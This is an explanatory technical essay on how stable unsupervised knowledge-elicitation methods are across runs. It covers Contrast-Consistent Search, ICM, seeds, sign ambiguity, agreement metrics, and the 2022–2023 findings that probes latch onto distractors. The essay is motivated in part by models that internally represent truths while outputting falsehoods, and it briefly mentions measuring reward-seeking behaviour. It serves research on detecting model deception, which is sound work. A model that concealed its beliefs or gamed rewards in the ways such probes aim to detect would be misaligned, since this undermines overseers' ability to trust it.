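# Run-to-run stability of unsupervised knowledge elicitation

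## What can differ between two runs of the same elicitation

Unsupervised knowledge elicitation means extracting what a language model represents as true without giving the method any correct answers. Researchers want to do this because what a model writes can differ from what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people will imitate their mistakes, and that a model trained to write text people rate highly can produce errors the raters don't notice.

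Training on correct answers would help, but somebody has to supply them, and human labels hold the model back on tasks where people are less accurate than it is. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts and asked which post a man had written. The annotators scored 60%, while a language model scored about 80% using labels it had generated itself. It generated them with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other.

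Some evidence also suggests that a model can internally represent the right answer while writing a wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that classifiers applied to a model's middle layers remained accurate on examples where the model had been trained to output something false.

Many elicitation methods start from random numbers, so two runs on the same model and questions can produce different answers. Because no correct answers are available, nobody can simply check which run did better.

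### From a question to an answer

A contrast pair is one question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The analyst feeds both texts to the model, which computes vectors of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). The analyst keeps one vector per text, often the one for the last token. The analyst then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector, so that the final word alone no longer separates the two texts.

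A probe is a small classifier that turns such a vector x into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·x + b)

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is an offset, and σ is a function that maps any number to the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the "Yes" text scores 0.9 and the "No" text 0.1. The probability of "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, so the probe's answer is "Yes". An ordinary supervised probe fits θ to known answers. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, instead searches for a θ that gives confident and opposite scores to the two texts in each pair.

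### Seeds, runs and restarts

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a computation. A run is one complete execution of a method and produces one set of answers. A restart is one of several optimizations within a run, only one of which is kept.

The literature doesn't always distinguish runs from restarts. Burns and colleagues optimized CCS ten times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest loss, the quantity that training minimizes. They called each of the ten a "run", but they are restarts that together make up one run. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, trained CCS with 50 seeds and reported every result, which gives 50 runs. The same distinction applies to supervised probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training each probe on 100 seeds and keeping the one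 with the lowest validation loss. This selection reduced test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed.

A single accuracy from the best of ten restarts does not show how much accuracy varies between runs that differ only in their seed. The ± figure beside an accuracy may not measure this either. For example, Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, but that deviation is across differently worded prompts.

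### Where the variation comes from

The optimizer's starting point is the easiest source of variation to isolate. CCS starts from a random θ and improves it step by step, so different starting points can lead to different final values of θ. Farquhar and colleagues varied only the starting point for CCS. Schouten and Bloem (2025) did the same in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, using 30 seeds per dataset.

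The data can also differ between runs. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from most of their datasets and split them 60/40 into training and test questions. If each run draws a new split, part of the spread in accuracy comes from the test set. With 400 test questions and a true accuracy of 70%, random sampling alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The makeup of the training set matters too, since *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when the training questions have unequal numbers of true and false answers.

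Experimenters often change several of these things at once. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of probes on models during training, includes a three-seed replication in which each seed set both the data split and the probe's starting point, so the spread across seeds reflects both. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five fine-tuning runs of one model that differed only in which documents the training sample contained. The rate of the behaviour under study ranged from 82% to 88% at one checkpoint and from 82% to 86% at the last. The paper cautions that these ranges don't cover variation between optimizer seeds.

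ICM also has random steps, although it has no probe to initialize. Wen and colleagues describe a search that puts random labels on a few examples (typically eight), then repeatedly picks an example at random and proposes a label for it. The search accepts any proposal that raises the overall score, and it accepts one that changes the score by a negative amount Δ with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. One seed can therefore control the first labels, the order of the examples and which proposals the search accepts. Order has no comparable role in the CCS experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, because they used the whole training set at every step.

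Two runs can start from different labels. Wen and colleagues compared random, entirely correct and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variance, and entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model.

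Runs can also differ when a language model samples its next word at random from the probabilities it has computed. CCS avoids this because it uses the model's activations, which are the same for the same text apart from rounding, and ICM avoids it by proposing the most probable label. But sampling can also affect the dataset. Wen and colleagues built their mathematics task from solutions sampled from language models, so a new set of solutions would change the questions even if the search used the same seed.

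Runs can also differ in the analyst's choices of prompt, layer and token, which changing the seed does not vary. Farquhar and colleagues tried three natural wordings of a TruthfulQA prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and got clearly different accuracies. Wen and colleagues found that CCS accuracy depended strongly on the layer. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) added short text after the answer. On the last layer of GPT-J, adding a full stop changed nothing, but adding "That's right!" made CCS much worse.

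These choices also affect how much the results vary across seeds. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Schouten and Bloem measured an accuracy of 71 ± 14% across seeds when they read the activations at the answer word, and 85 ± 6% at the full stop just after it. I'd therefore be wary of applying a seed spread measured with one prompt, layer and token to another combination.

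| Source of variation | Does a new seed change it? |
|---|---|
| Starting point of the probe | Yes, in CCS |
| Sample and split of the questions | Only if the code draws them from that seed |
| Order of the questions | Yes in ICM; irrelevant when CCS trains on all the data at once |
| Initial labels | Yes, in ICM |
| Text sampled from a model | Only if each run samples it afresh |
| Prompt, layer and token | No |

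### Measures that need labels and measures that don't

Stability is usually summarized by the standard deviation of accuracy across runs. For R runs with accuracies a₁ to a_R and mean ā, it is the square root of Σ(aᵣ − ā)²/(R − 1). The range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. Computing either measure requires knowing the correct answers, so an analyst can do it on a benchmark but not on the questions for which unsupervised elicitation would be most useful. The standard deviation can also mislead when runs fall into two groups, because it measures spread around a mean that may be far from every run's accuracy. If half of the runs score 95% and half 55%, the mean is 75%.

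Between-run agreement, the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer, needs no labels. (Whether agreement is evidence of truth is another question, since two runs can share a mistake.) Agreement has to be read against chance. Two runs that each answer "Yes" 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions even if their answers were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

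Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each run answers "Yes" and "No". Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. When Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with another method, they used a different baseline, the agreement expected of two independent methods with the observed accuracies. Unlike pₑ, that baseline requires labels.

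A method's results can agree closely under one kind of change and much less under another. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tested methods for detecting what a model knows under small changes to the prompt. On Mistral-7B, the agreement score for one method based on token probabilities was 0.963 when the spacing changed and 0.450 when the answer options changed.

We can also compare two probes without labels by taking the cosine between their directions, which is θ₁·θ₂ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In high-dimensional spaces, random directions are almost perpendicular. Their cosines in d dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA, one of the models Roger tested, and 0.016 for the 4,096 of GPT-J. This is why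 he called a cosine of 0.4 already quite big, though it corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

### Sign ambiguity

An unsupervised probe separates statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every score p to 1 − p. The cat question then scores 0.1 for the "Yes" text and 0.9 for the "No" text. These scores are as confident as before and still sum to 1, but the answer is now "No".

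Raw agreement between two runs can be badly misleading, because the runs may find nearly the same grouping but name the groups differently. Suppose two runs answer 100 yes-or-no questions and agree on only 12. Flipping every answer of one run raises the agreement to 88. If each run answers "Yes" half of the time, kappa goes from −0.76 to 0.76. The least stable result is agreement near 50%, which flipping barely changes. Comparisons of directions should likewise ignore sign by using the absolute value of the cosine.

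Scoring accuracy requires choosing a sign. Burns and colleagues took whichever sign was more accurate on the test set. Farquhar and colleagues did the same in most of their experiments and called the step "truth-disambiguation". As Roger noted, this extracts one bit of information from the test labels, and it raises the average score of random guessing. On 100 independent questions, random guessing gets 50 right on average, with a typical deviation of about 4 in either direction. Choosing the better sign turns a score below 50 into one equally far above it, which raises the average to about 54%. For n questions, the increase is roughly 1/√(2πn), or 2 percentage points at 400 questions.

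The lift is much larger for a probe whose answers aren't independent coin flips. Activations often form clusters, and a random direction may put most true statements on one side or the other. Roger found that untrained random probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets under this scoring. A CCS probe has to exceed that figure on those datasets before any of its accuracy can be attributed to training.

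Burns and colleagues also described a way to find the sign without labels, at least in principle. Suppose a probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups. If the groups are true and false, one statement is true and the other false, so the statement joining them with "and" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in is therefore the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such combinations and the probe tracks truth.

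### Same accuracy, same answers, same direction

"Stable" can mean that runs reach the same accuracy, that they give the same answer to each question, or that they find the same direction. The first doesn't imply the second. In this constructed example, with wrong answers in bold, both runs score 70%:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
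| Correct answer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Run A | **No** | **Yes** | **No** | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Run B | Yes | No | Yes | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The seed spread is zero, yet the runs disagree on six questions out of ten. Kappa is −0.15, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance. An analyst without labels who saw 40% agreement would flip run B's answers to raise agreement to 60%, which would lower run B's accuracy from 70% to 30%.

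If two runs both have accuracy a, and a is at least one half, the share of questions they disagree on can be anywhere from 0 to 2(1 − a). That maximum is 10% at 95% accuracy and 60% at 70% accuracy, so equal scores guarantee similar answers only when accuracy is high.

Two runs can also give the same answers but find different directions. With 600 contrast pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the 1,200 activation vectors leave at least 2,896 dimensions perpendicular to all of them. Adding any vector from those dimensions to θ changes no score on those pairs, but it may change the answers to new questions. Roger found at least 20 mutually perpendicular probes with similar accuracy. In a reply to his post, Burns said he was more interested in how many of these directions were "functionally equivalent", meaning that they sort statements into roughly the same true and false groups. Functional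 equivalence seems the right test for someone who only wants answers, provided the test includes questions the probes weren't trained on. But someone who wants to edit the model along the direction, or to erase the direction, needs the direction itself to be stable.

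## 2022: Contrast-Consistent Search and its repeated restarts

CCS relies on the fact that the "Yes" and "No" answers to a clear question can't both be right. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features inside a language model follow this pattern, so a direction that does might be the model's internal representation of truth. They searched for such directions using gradient descent, which improves a probe in small steps from a random starting point.

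### Building and centring the pairs

The analyst first turns each task into questions with two possible answers. For a film review, one text reads "Is the sentiment of 'I loved this movie.' positive or negative?" followed by "positive", and the other ends in "negative". For news articles with several possible topics, Burns and colleagues offered the correct topic and a wrong one drawn at random. They wrote or borrowed about nine wordings of the prompt for each dataset.

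The analyst keeps the last-token activations of both texts and centres each side as described earlier. Without centring, a probe could detect only the final word, scoring every "Yes" text 1 and every "No" text 0. Those scores would be maximally confident and opposite, but the predicted answer would always be "Yes", which is correct for only half of a balanced dataset. Centring gives the two sides the same average along every direction, which prevents this mistake but not others.

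The vectors also need a common scale. In an earlier version of their paper, Burns and colleagues describe dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. In the later version, they describe dividing whole vectors by a multiple of their average length. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of errors in the first public code, says the later description is closer to what the code did. It also reports that the code normalized the data before splitting it, so the test questions had a small influence on the training vectors.

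### The loss

Write p⁺ for the probe's score on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its score on the "No" text. The loss for one pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, consistency, is zero when the two scores sum to 1, and the second, confidence, is zero when the smaller score is 0. Both are needed because a probe that always outputs 0.5 makes the consistency term zero, and one that always outputs 0 makes the confidence term zero. Training minimizes the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs.

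As before, the probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here is how four sets of scores for the same question compare:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| A with its sign reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
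| Constant guess | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Probe B has a fifth of probe A's loss and gives the opposite answer. If the correct answer is "Yes", probe B is wrong despite its lower loss. A single pair has little effect in practice because the loss is averaged over hundreds or thousands of pairs, but the formula doesn't use the correct answer for any of them.

A smaller oddity in the third row is that reversing probe A's sign cuts its loss from 0.05 to 0.02. The two signs have equal loss only when the scores sum to exactly 1. Otherwise, the version whose scores sum to less than 1 has the lower loss, so one sign can have a lower loss than the other for a reason unrelated to truth.

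### Why the starting point matters

Suppose one pair's scores start at 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.50 for "No", and can move freely. The slope of the loss is 0.1 in the "Yes" score and 1.1 in the "No" score, so gradient descent at first lowers both, but the "No" score eleven times as fast. Once the sum drops below 1, the consistency term pushes the "Yes" score back up, and the pair ends near 1 and 0. If the starting scores are swapped, the same steps lead to 0 and 1, so the final answer depends on which score starts 0.05 higher.

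In a real probe, one direction θ produces all the scores, so the pairs can't move separately. A step that lowers the loss on some pairs will raise it on others, and the final solution depends on which pairs the initial direction put on the same side. If every pair ends up reversed, the probe has found the same grouping with the opposite sign, but if only some do, it has found a different grouping, perhaps one based on the topic or tone of the texts. Gradient descent only moves in directions that lower the loss, so it can't leave a poor solution when reaching a better one would first require raising the loss.

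Farquhar and colleagues proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the Contrast-Consistent Search loss equally well. They also built a dataset in which an anti-capitalist character called Alice answers questions about companies wrongly and all other questions correctly. About half of the probes they trained on data of this kind picked up Alice's anti-capitalism instead of the truth.

### Ten restarts and one survivor

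According to the appendix to the 2022 paper, Burns and colleagues treated the offset b as one more coordinate of θ and drew the combined vector at random with length 1. They trained it for 1,000 passes through the data with AdamW, a standard optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. They chose a learning rate of 0.01 because it reliably produced a low loss. They ran the whole procedure ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

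The restarts take little compute, because the analyst computes the activations once and each restart trains only a linear probe. They also seem to differ only in their starting point. In *discovering latent knowledge without supervision*, a code walkthrough that takes much of its code from the authors' repository, every training step uses all the training pairs at once, so their order makes no difference.

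Burns and colleagues also used the loss to choose where to take activations from in their three models that have both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They used whichever half generally gave the lower loss, which was the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA.

Picking the run with the lowest loss doesn't show which group of statements is true. Besides the "and" test described earlier, the paper's appendix proposes a test with "or". If two statements have opposite truth values, joining them with "or" should give a true statement. The reported accuracies instead rely on the test labels to decide which group is true. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

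The first public CCS repository also contained faulty code. According to the list of bugs, its linear probe lacked the function σ that keeps scores between 0 and 1, and its training loop had an indentation error. Roger explains in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that the experiments used code from a separate zip file, but he warns of major bugs in both versions. A failed reproduction from that period may therefore be due more to the code than to the seed.

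### The 2022 accuracies and their error figures

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two reference points. "Zero-shot" means asking the model and taking the answer it considers more probable, and the calibrated version shifts the threshold so that each answer comes up half the time. Logistic regression, a supervised probe, served as a ceiling. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over ten datasets, with the paper's bracketed error figures:

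| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 62.1 (4.1) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 78.5 (3.8) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 61.7 (2.5) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 71.5 (3.0) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 82.1 (2.7) | 89.8 (1.9) |
| T0 | 90.5 (2.7) | 77.6 (3.3) | 90.5 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 (6.1) | 71.2 (3.2) | 83.7 (2.4) |

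The mean excludes T0 because that model's training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by 4.0 points on average, but T5 accounts for well over half of that gain. The average gain across the other four models is about 1.9 points.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also tested misleading prompts. With a series of wrong answers placed before each question, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper notes that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may not have happened because the answers were wrong.

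These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the six models date from 2019 to 2021 and success on sentiment and topic questions is weak evidence of success in harder uses. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested existing techniques under three more realistic conditions and found that none reliably performed well.

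The numbers in brackets are the standard deviations across prompt wordings, averaged over the datasets. In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained one probe on all the wordings of a dataset together. The deviation therefore measures how much the same probe's accuracy varies between wordings, and doesn't include any variation from retraining with a new starting point.

The appendix also gives a standard error of at most 0.8 points for the averages, which accounts for the sampling of test questions. Nine datasets supplied 400 test questions each and the tenth supplied 200, for a total of 3,800, and 1/(2√3800) is about 0.008, or 0.8 points. On this basis, the paper called the 4-point advantage over zero-shot significant at the 0.00001 level.

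That calculation leaves out variation across seeds, but the effect on the overall mean is probably modest. The mean covers 50 separately trained probes, one for each combination of five models and ten datasets, and independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, which is less than the 14 points Schouten and Bloem later measured in one setting. The mean of 50 would then vary by about 1.4 points. Adding the 0.8 points from sampling questions gives a combined standard error of about 1.6, so the 4-point lead would be 2.5 standard errors instead of 4.9. The lead would probably still hold, but with much less certainty than the paper claims.

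The rows for single models are less reliable. Each averages only ten probes, so under the same assumption the seed alone gives a deviation of 3.2 points, which is larger than the gap between CCS and zero-shot for RoBERTa, DeBERTa or UnifiedQA.

The paper's one set of repeated runs tested how much data CCS needs. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, drawing a fresh sample 32 times at each size. They published the average of the 32 accuracies but not their spread. CCS sometimes did well with a single pair, which they took as a sign that the truth direction is easy to find. Roger's untrained probes also scored high, which suggests that CCS's success on the easy datasets may owe little to training.

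Probes also transferred between datasets. Training on Amazon reviews alone gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across all the datasets, 0.6 points higher than training on each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues concluded that CCS can find a "functionally similar direction" from different training data. This is encouraging for stability, but probes with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual examples, particularly when that accuracy is around 70%.

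### Does the lowest loss mark the most accurate probe?

Keeping the restart with the lowest loss helps only if lower loss is associated with higher accuracy. Burns and colleagues don't report the accuracies of the nine restarts they discarded, so their paper doesn't test this directly. In his reply to Roger, Burns said they hadn't looked at loss much and that he thought accuracy was quite a bit more important.

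Roger measured the loss on test questions for UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He found that the loss was sometimes higher than 0.20, the loss of a constant guess, while accuracy stayed high. This can happen because accuracy depends only on which text scores higher, while the loss also depends on how far the scores are from 0 and 1. Suppose a probe scores the "Yes" text 0.99 and the "No" text 0.90, rating both as almost certainly true. The loss is about 1.60, eight times that of the constant guess. But after the averaging step the probability of "Yes" is 0.545, so the probe is still right if the correct answer is "Yes".

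Roger also found that removing weight decay made the test loss much worse but lowered accuracy only somewhat.

These results concern the loss on new questions, while the method selects among restarts by their loss on the training pairs. In his reply, Burns said he didn't consider the distinction between training and test sets essential, because the method needs no labels and an analyst can include the questions of interest in the training data. This is a fair defence of measuring loss on the training pairs, but it doesn't show that the restart with the lowest training loss gives the most accurate answers. A probe that overfits can reach a low training loss for reasons unrelated to truth.

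Roger's runs of CCS with ten seeds on single datasets give indirect evidence about whether the rule for selecting a restart matters. On the datasets where its accuracy was high, CCS found roughly the same direction each time, so it would hardly matter which restart the analyst kept. The rule matters more when restarts disagree, which seems most likely on the harder datasets, but Roger's similarity result doesn't cover those.

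Some evidence links low loss to correct answers, but across questions rather than restarts. In *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a student project at Stanford, Byun and Baker applied CCS to a version of RoBERTa with the same ten random starts. They reported accuracies of 87.5% on IMDB film reviews and 88.9% on Amazon reviews, but not the spread across seeds. They then kept only the questions on which the probe's two scores were far apart. A gap close to 1 means a loss close to 0, so a strict threshold selects low-loss questions. Using labels to find the thresholds, they could keep 29% of the IMDB questions at 99% accuracy, compared with 8% when they filtered by the model's own output scores. Within one good probe, answers were more often correct when the two scores were furthest apart. But a probe that had learned to detect tone or topic could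 give equally clear scores, and comparing its loss with that of a probe that tracks truth might not reveal the difference.

EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, described the effectiveness of CCS as "highly variable across different runs, datasets, and models" and warned that finding a good probe might take many trials. The group gave no figures for the variation. More trials make it more likely that at least one probe is accurate, but an analyst without labels still has to identify it, and CCS provides only the loss as a guide.

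## 2023 to 2024: Many different answers satisfy the same objective

In 2023 several researchers argued that CCS can return bad probes because of a flaw in its objective, not only because gradient descent sometimes gets stuck. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss while sorting questions by something unrelated to truth. A better optimizer doesn't fix this. Neither do more restarts, because even if one of them finds the truth direction, its loss may be no lower than that of a probe unrelated to truth.

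### A zero-loss probe for every labelling

Farquhar and colleagues proved this with a short construction. Take any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0. The rule could be the correct answer, but it could also be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Then build a probe in two steps:

1. Where the rule gives 1, score the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0.
2. Where the rule gives 0, score the "Yes" text 0 and the "No" text 1.

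The two scores always sum to 1, so the consistency term of the CCS loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's answers simply reproduce the rule. Here is the animal rule applied to four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Rule | "Yes" score | "No" score | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
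| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe has perfect loss but 50% accuracy. For 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 10³⁰, and each has a probe with perfect loss.

A second theorem, proved for a corrected version of the loss, shows that for any trained probe and any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss. Wherever the trained probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replacing both scores p with 1 − p reverses it. Scores that summed to s now sum to 2 − s, which is just as far from 1, so the consistency term stays the same. The original confidence term can change, because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replaced it with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and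 1 − p⁻, both in the proof and in their experiments. With this term, the earlier example of a probe scoring 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.02 both before and after its scores are reversed.

### What a linear probe can express

Both theorems allow the probe to give each question any scores, but real CCS probes have less freedom. The function σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the probes' loss can approach zero but not reach it. A linear probe also computes every score from one direction θ and one offset b, so it may be unable to produce some labellings. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that training will find any particular labelling.

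The protection linearity gives depends on the number of pairs. For example, 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions give 600 "Yes" vectors and 600 "No" vectors, and centring makes each set sum to zero. If the 1,200 vectors have no other linear relations among them, then for any choice of values that sum to zero within each set, there is a θ for which θ·x takes those values.

For a labelling that marks k of the questions "Yes", let θ·x be 600 − k for the "Yes" texts of those questions and −k for the other "Yes" texts, and let each "No" text have the opposite value of its partner. The "Yes" values and the "No" values each sum to zero, as required. Making θ longer then pushes every score towards 0 or 1 and the loss towards zero. This works for every labelling except all "Yes" and all "No", which centring rules out. It is guaranteed only up to about 2,000 pairs, because beyond that there are more vectors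 than dimensions.

So on datasets the size of those in the 2022 experiments, requiring the probe to be linear may rule out almost no labellings. This argument covers only the training questions, and there is no reason to expect a probe that fits random labels on those to give sensible answers on new ones. Gradient descent will also reach some labellings much more easily than others. In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues concluded that if CCS works, it is because of inductive biases (the tendency of a particular model, prompt and optimizer to favour some solutions) rather than the logic of the loss.

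### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which labellings training finds in practice. They added competing features to three of the 2022 datasets: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (questions about a passage), and DBpedia (classifying texts by topic). They used Chinchilla and two 11-billion-parameter models, T5 and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL). They ran each method with 50 seeds.

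They also ran two simpler methods that ignore consistency. Both use the difference between the two vectors in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which these differences vary most and splits the questions at zero along that direction. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest, with both texts in a pair getting the same word. On Chinchilla with film reviews, all the unsupervised methods scored well on sentiment before the change and 50%, which is chance, after it. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. A substantial number of the CCS seeds identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and the others found neither the word nor the sentiment.

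On DBpedia, the same change split Chinchilla's CCS probes differently, with some detecting the correct topic and others the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, but CCS probes from some seeds still detected them. With plain T5, every unsupervised method scored at chance on DBpedia, although a supervised probe could solve the task. The answer was present in T5's activations, but apparently not prominent enough for a method without labels to find.

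The second experiment used a more realistic prompt. It describes Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then states her opinion of the review. The researchers chose that opinion at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the actual sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this on Chinchilla and T5, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several. On Chinchilla the CCS seeds no longer split into two groups, but on T5-FLAN-XXL the CCS results were more divided, even with five mentions.

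These probes may read off what Alice believes, or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they may only detect whether two words in the prompt match. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and again at the end. The difference matters little for stability, since either way the runs converge on a feature that isn't the sentiment of the review.

The third experiment used the anti-capitalist Alice, who answers wrongly about companies. The prompt explains why she does this and gives worked examples, but doesn't include her answer to the final question. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose each probe's sign using only the other half, so a probe that followed Alice would be right on that half and wrong on companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did this, while PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both halves. Probes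 on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate throughout. On plain T5, CCS scored about 60% on the non-company texts and much better on companies with or without the anti-capitalist prompt, probably because the probe had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

All of these distractors are artificial, and the experiments don't measure how often a natural dataset contains a feature strong enough to displace truth. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an analyst may not notice a pattern in real data, such as some questions starting with "What" and others with "Why". They also built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show CCS recovering those beliefs, but got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug, a weak model, a wrong hypothesis or the absence of any robust direction. Scatter across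 seeds can have any of these causes, so it doesn't prove that two clear features are competing.

At least part of the variation between seeds also came from how the CCS optimizer searches. On Chinchilla, k-means did roughly as well as CCS on ordinary prompts, often with a higher average accuracy and always with much less variance, so the data evidently contained a grouping that a simple method could find reliably. In every combination of model and dataset that Farquhar and colleagues compared, CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods with their accuracies would. This suggests that the consistency requirement, which PCA lacks, contributes little to the answers.

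### How a centred probe can detect "Banana"

A reader of the post objected that a linear probe shouldn't be able to learn the banana rule. If it scores both texts in a pair 1 whenever they end in "Banana", the scores sum to 2 and the consistency term is 1, which is a terrible loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to respond to a combination of the answer word and the added word:

| | Ends in "Banana" | Ends in "Shed" |
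|---|---|---|
| Answer is "positive" | 1 | 0 |
| Answer is "negative" | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is the exclusive or of "is the answer positive?" and "is the last word Banana?", and no weighted sum of the two produces it. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model encodes the combination along a separate direction. Centring doesn't remove that direction, because the pattern is 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" ones, so both groups have the same average. The reader thought such a direction very unlikely, but tested for it on LLaMA-2-13B and found that Shah was right. Linear probes could detect such combinations almost perfectly, even when the model had no obvious use for them.

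This also makes the problem hard to fix with better normalization. In the film review task, truth has the same form as the banana rule, because a text is true when the review and the answer are both positive or both negative. A procedure that removed every such combination would remove the truth along with the distractor.

### Twenty perpendicular directions

Roger's experiments, published earlier in 2023, concern a different case, in which many probes are all fairly accurate. He trained an ordinary CCS probe, then a second one that had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and continued for 20 rounds. He credits the idea to Nora Belrose. As in his measurements of the loss, he used only datasets the models could solve.

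When Roger trained on all of a model's datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds, especially for UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. He concluded that CCS probably finds one of many truth-like directions. Burns had hoped there would be few, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick the right one. Roger noted that combinations of good directions are often good too. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and choosing among them takes 20 bits. He had tested these combinations only with an older version of his code and didn't include the results in the post.

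A commenter replied that a single feature, encoded redundantly, would produce the same result. Suppose each coordinate of the activation vector is the same quantity plus a little independent noise. Any one coordinate is then enough to estimate the quantity accurately, even though the coordinate directions are all perpendicular. If the quantity is normally distributed with 100 times the variance of the noise, two coordinates have the same sign about 95.5% of the time. Roger agreed that his definition of redundancy had been narrow and offered a simpler case, in which all the true points are at (1, …, 1) and all the false ones are at (−1, …, −1), so each coordinate classifies them perfectly.

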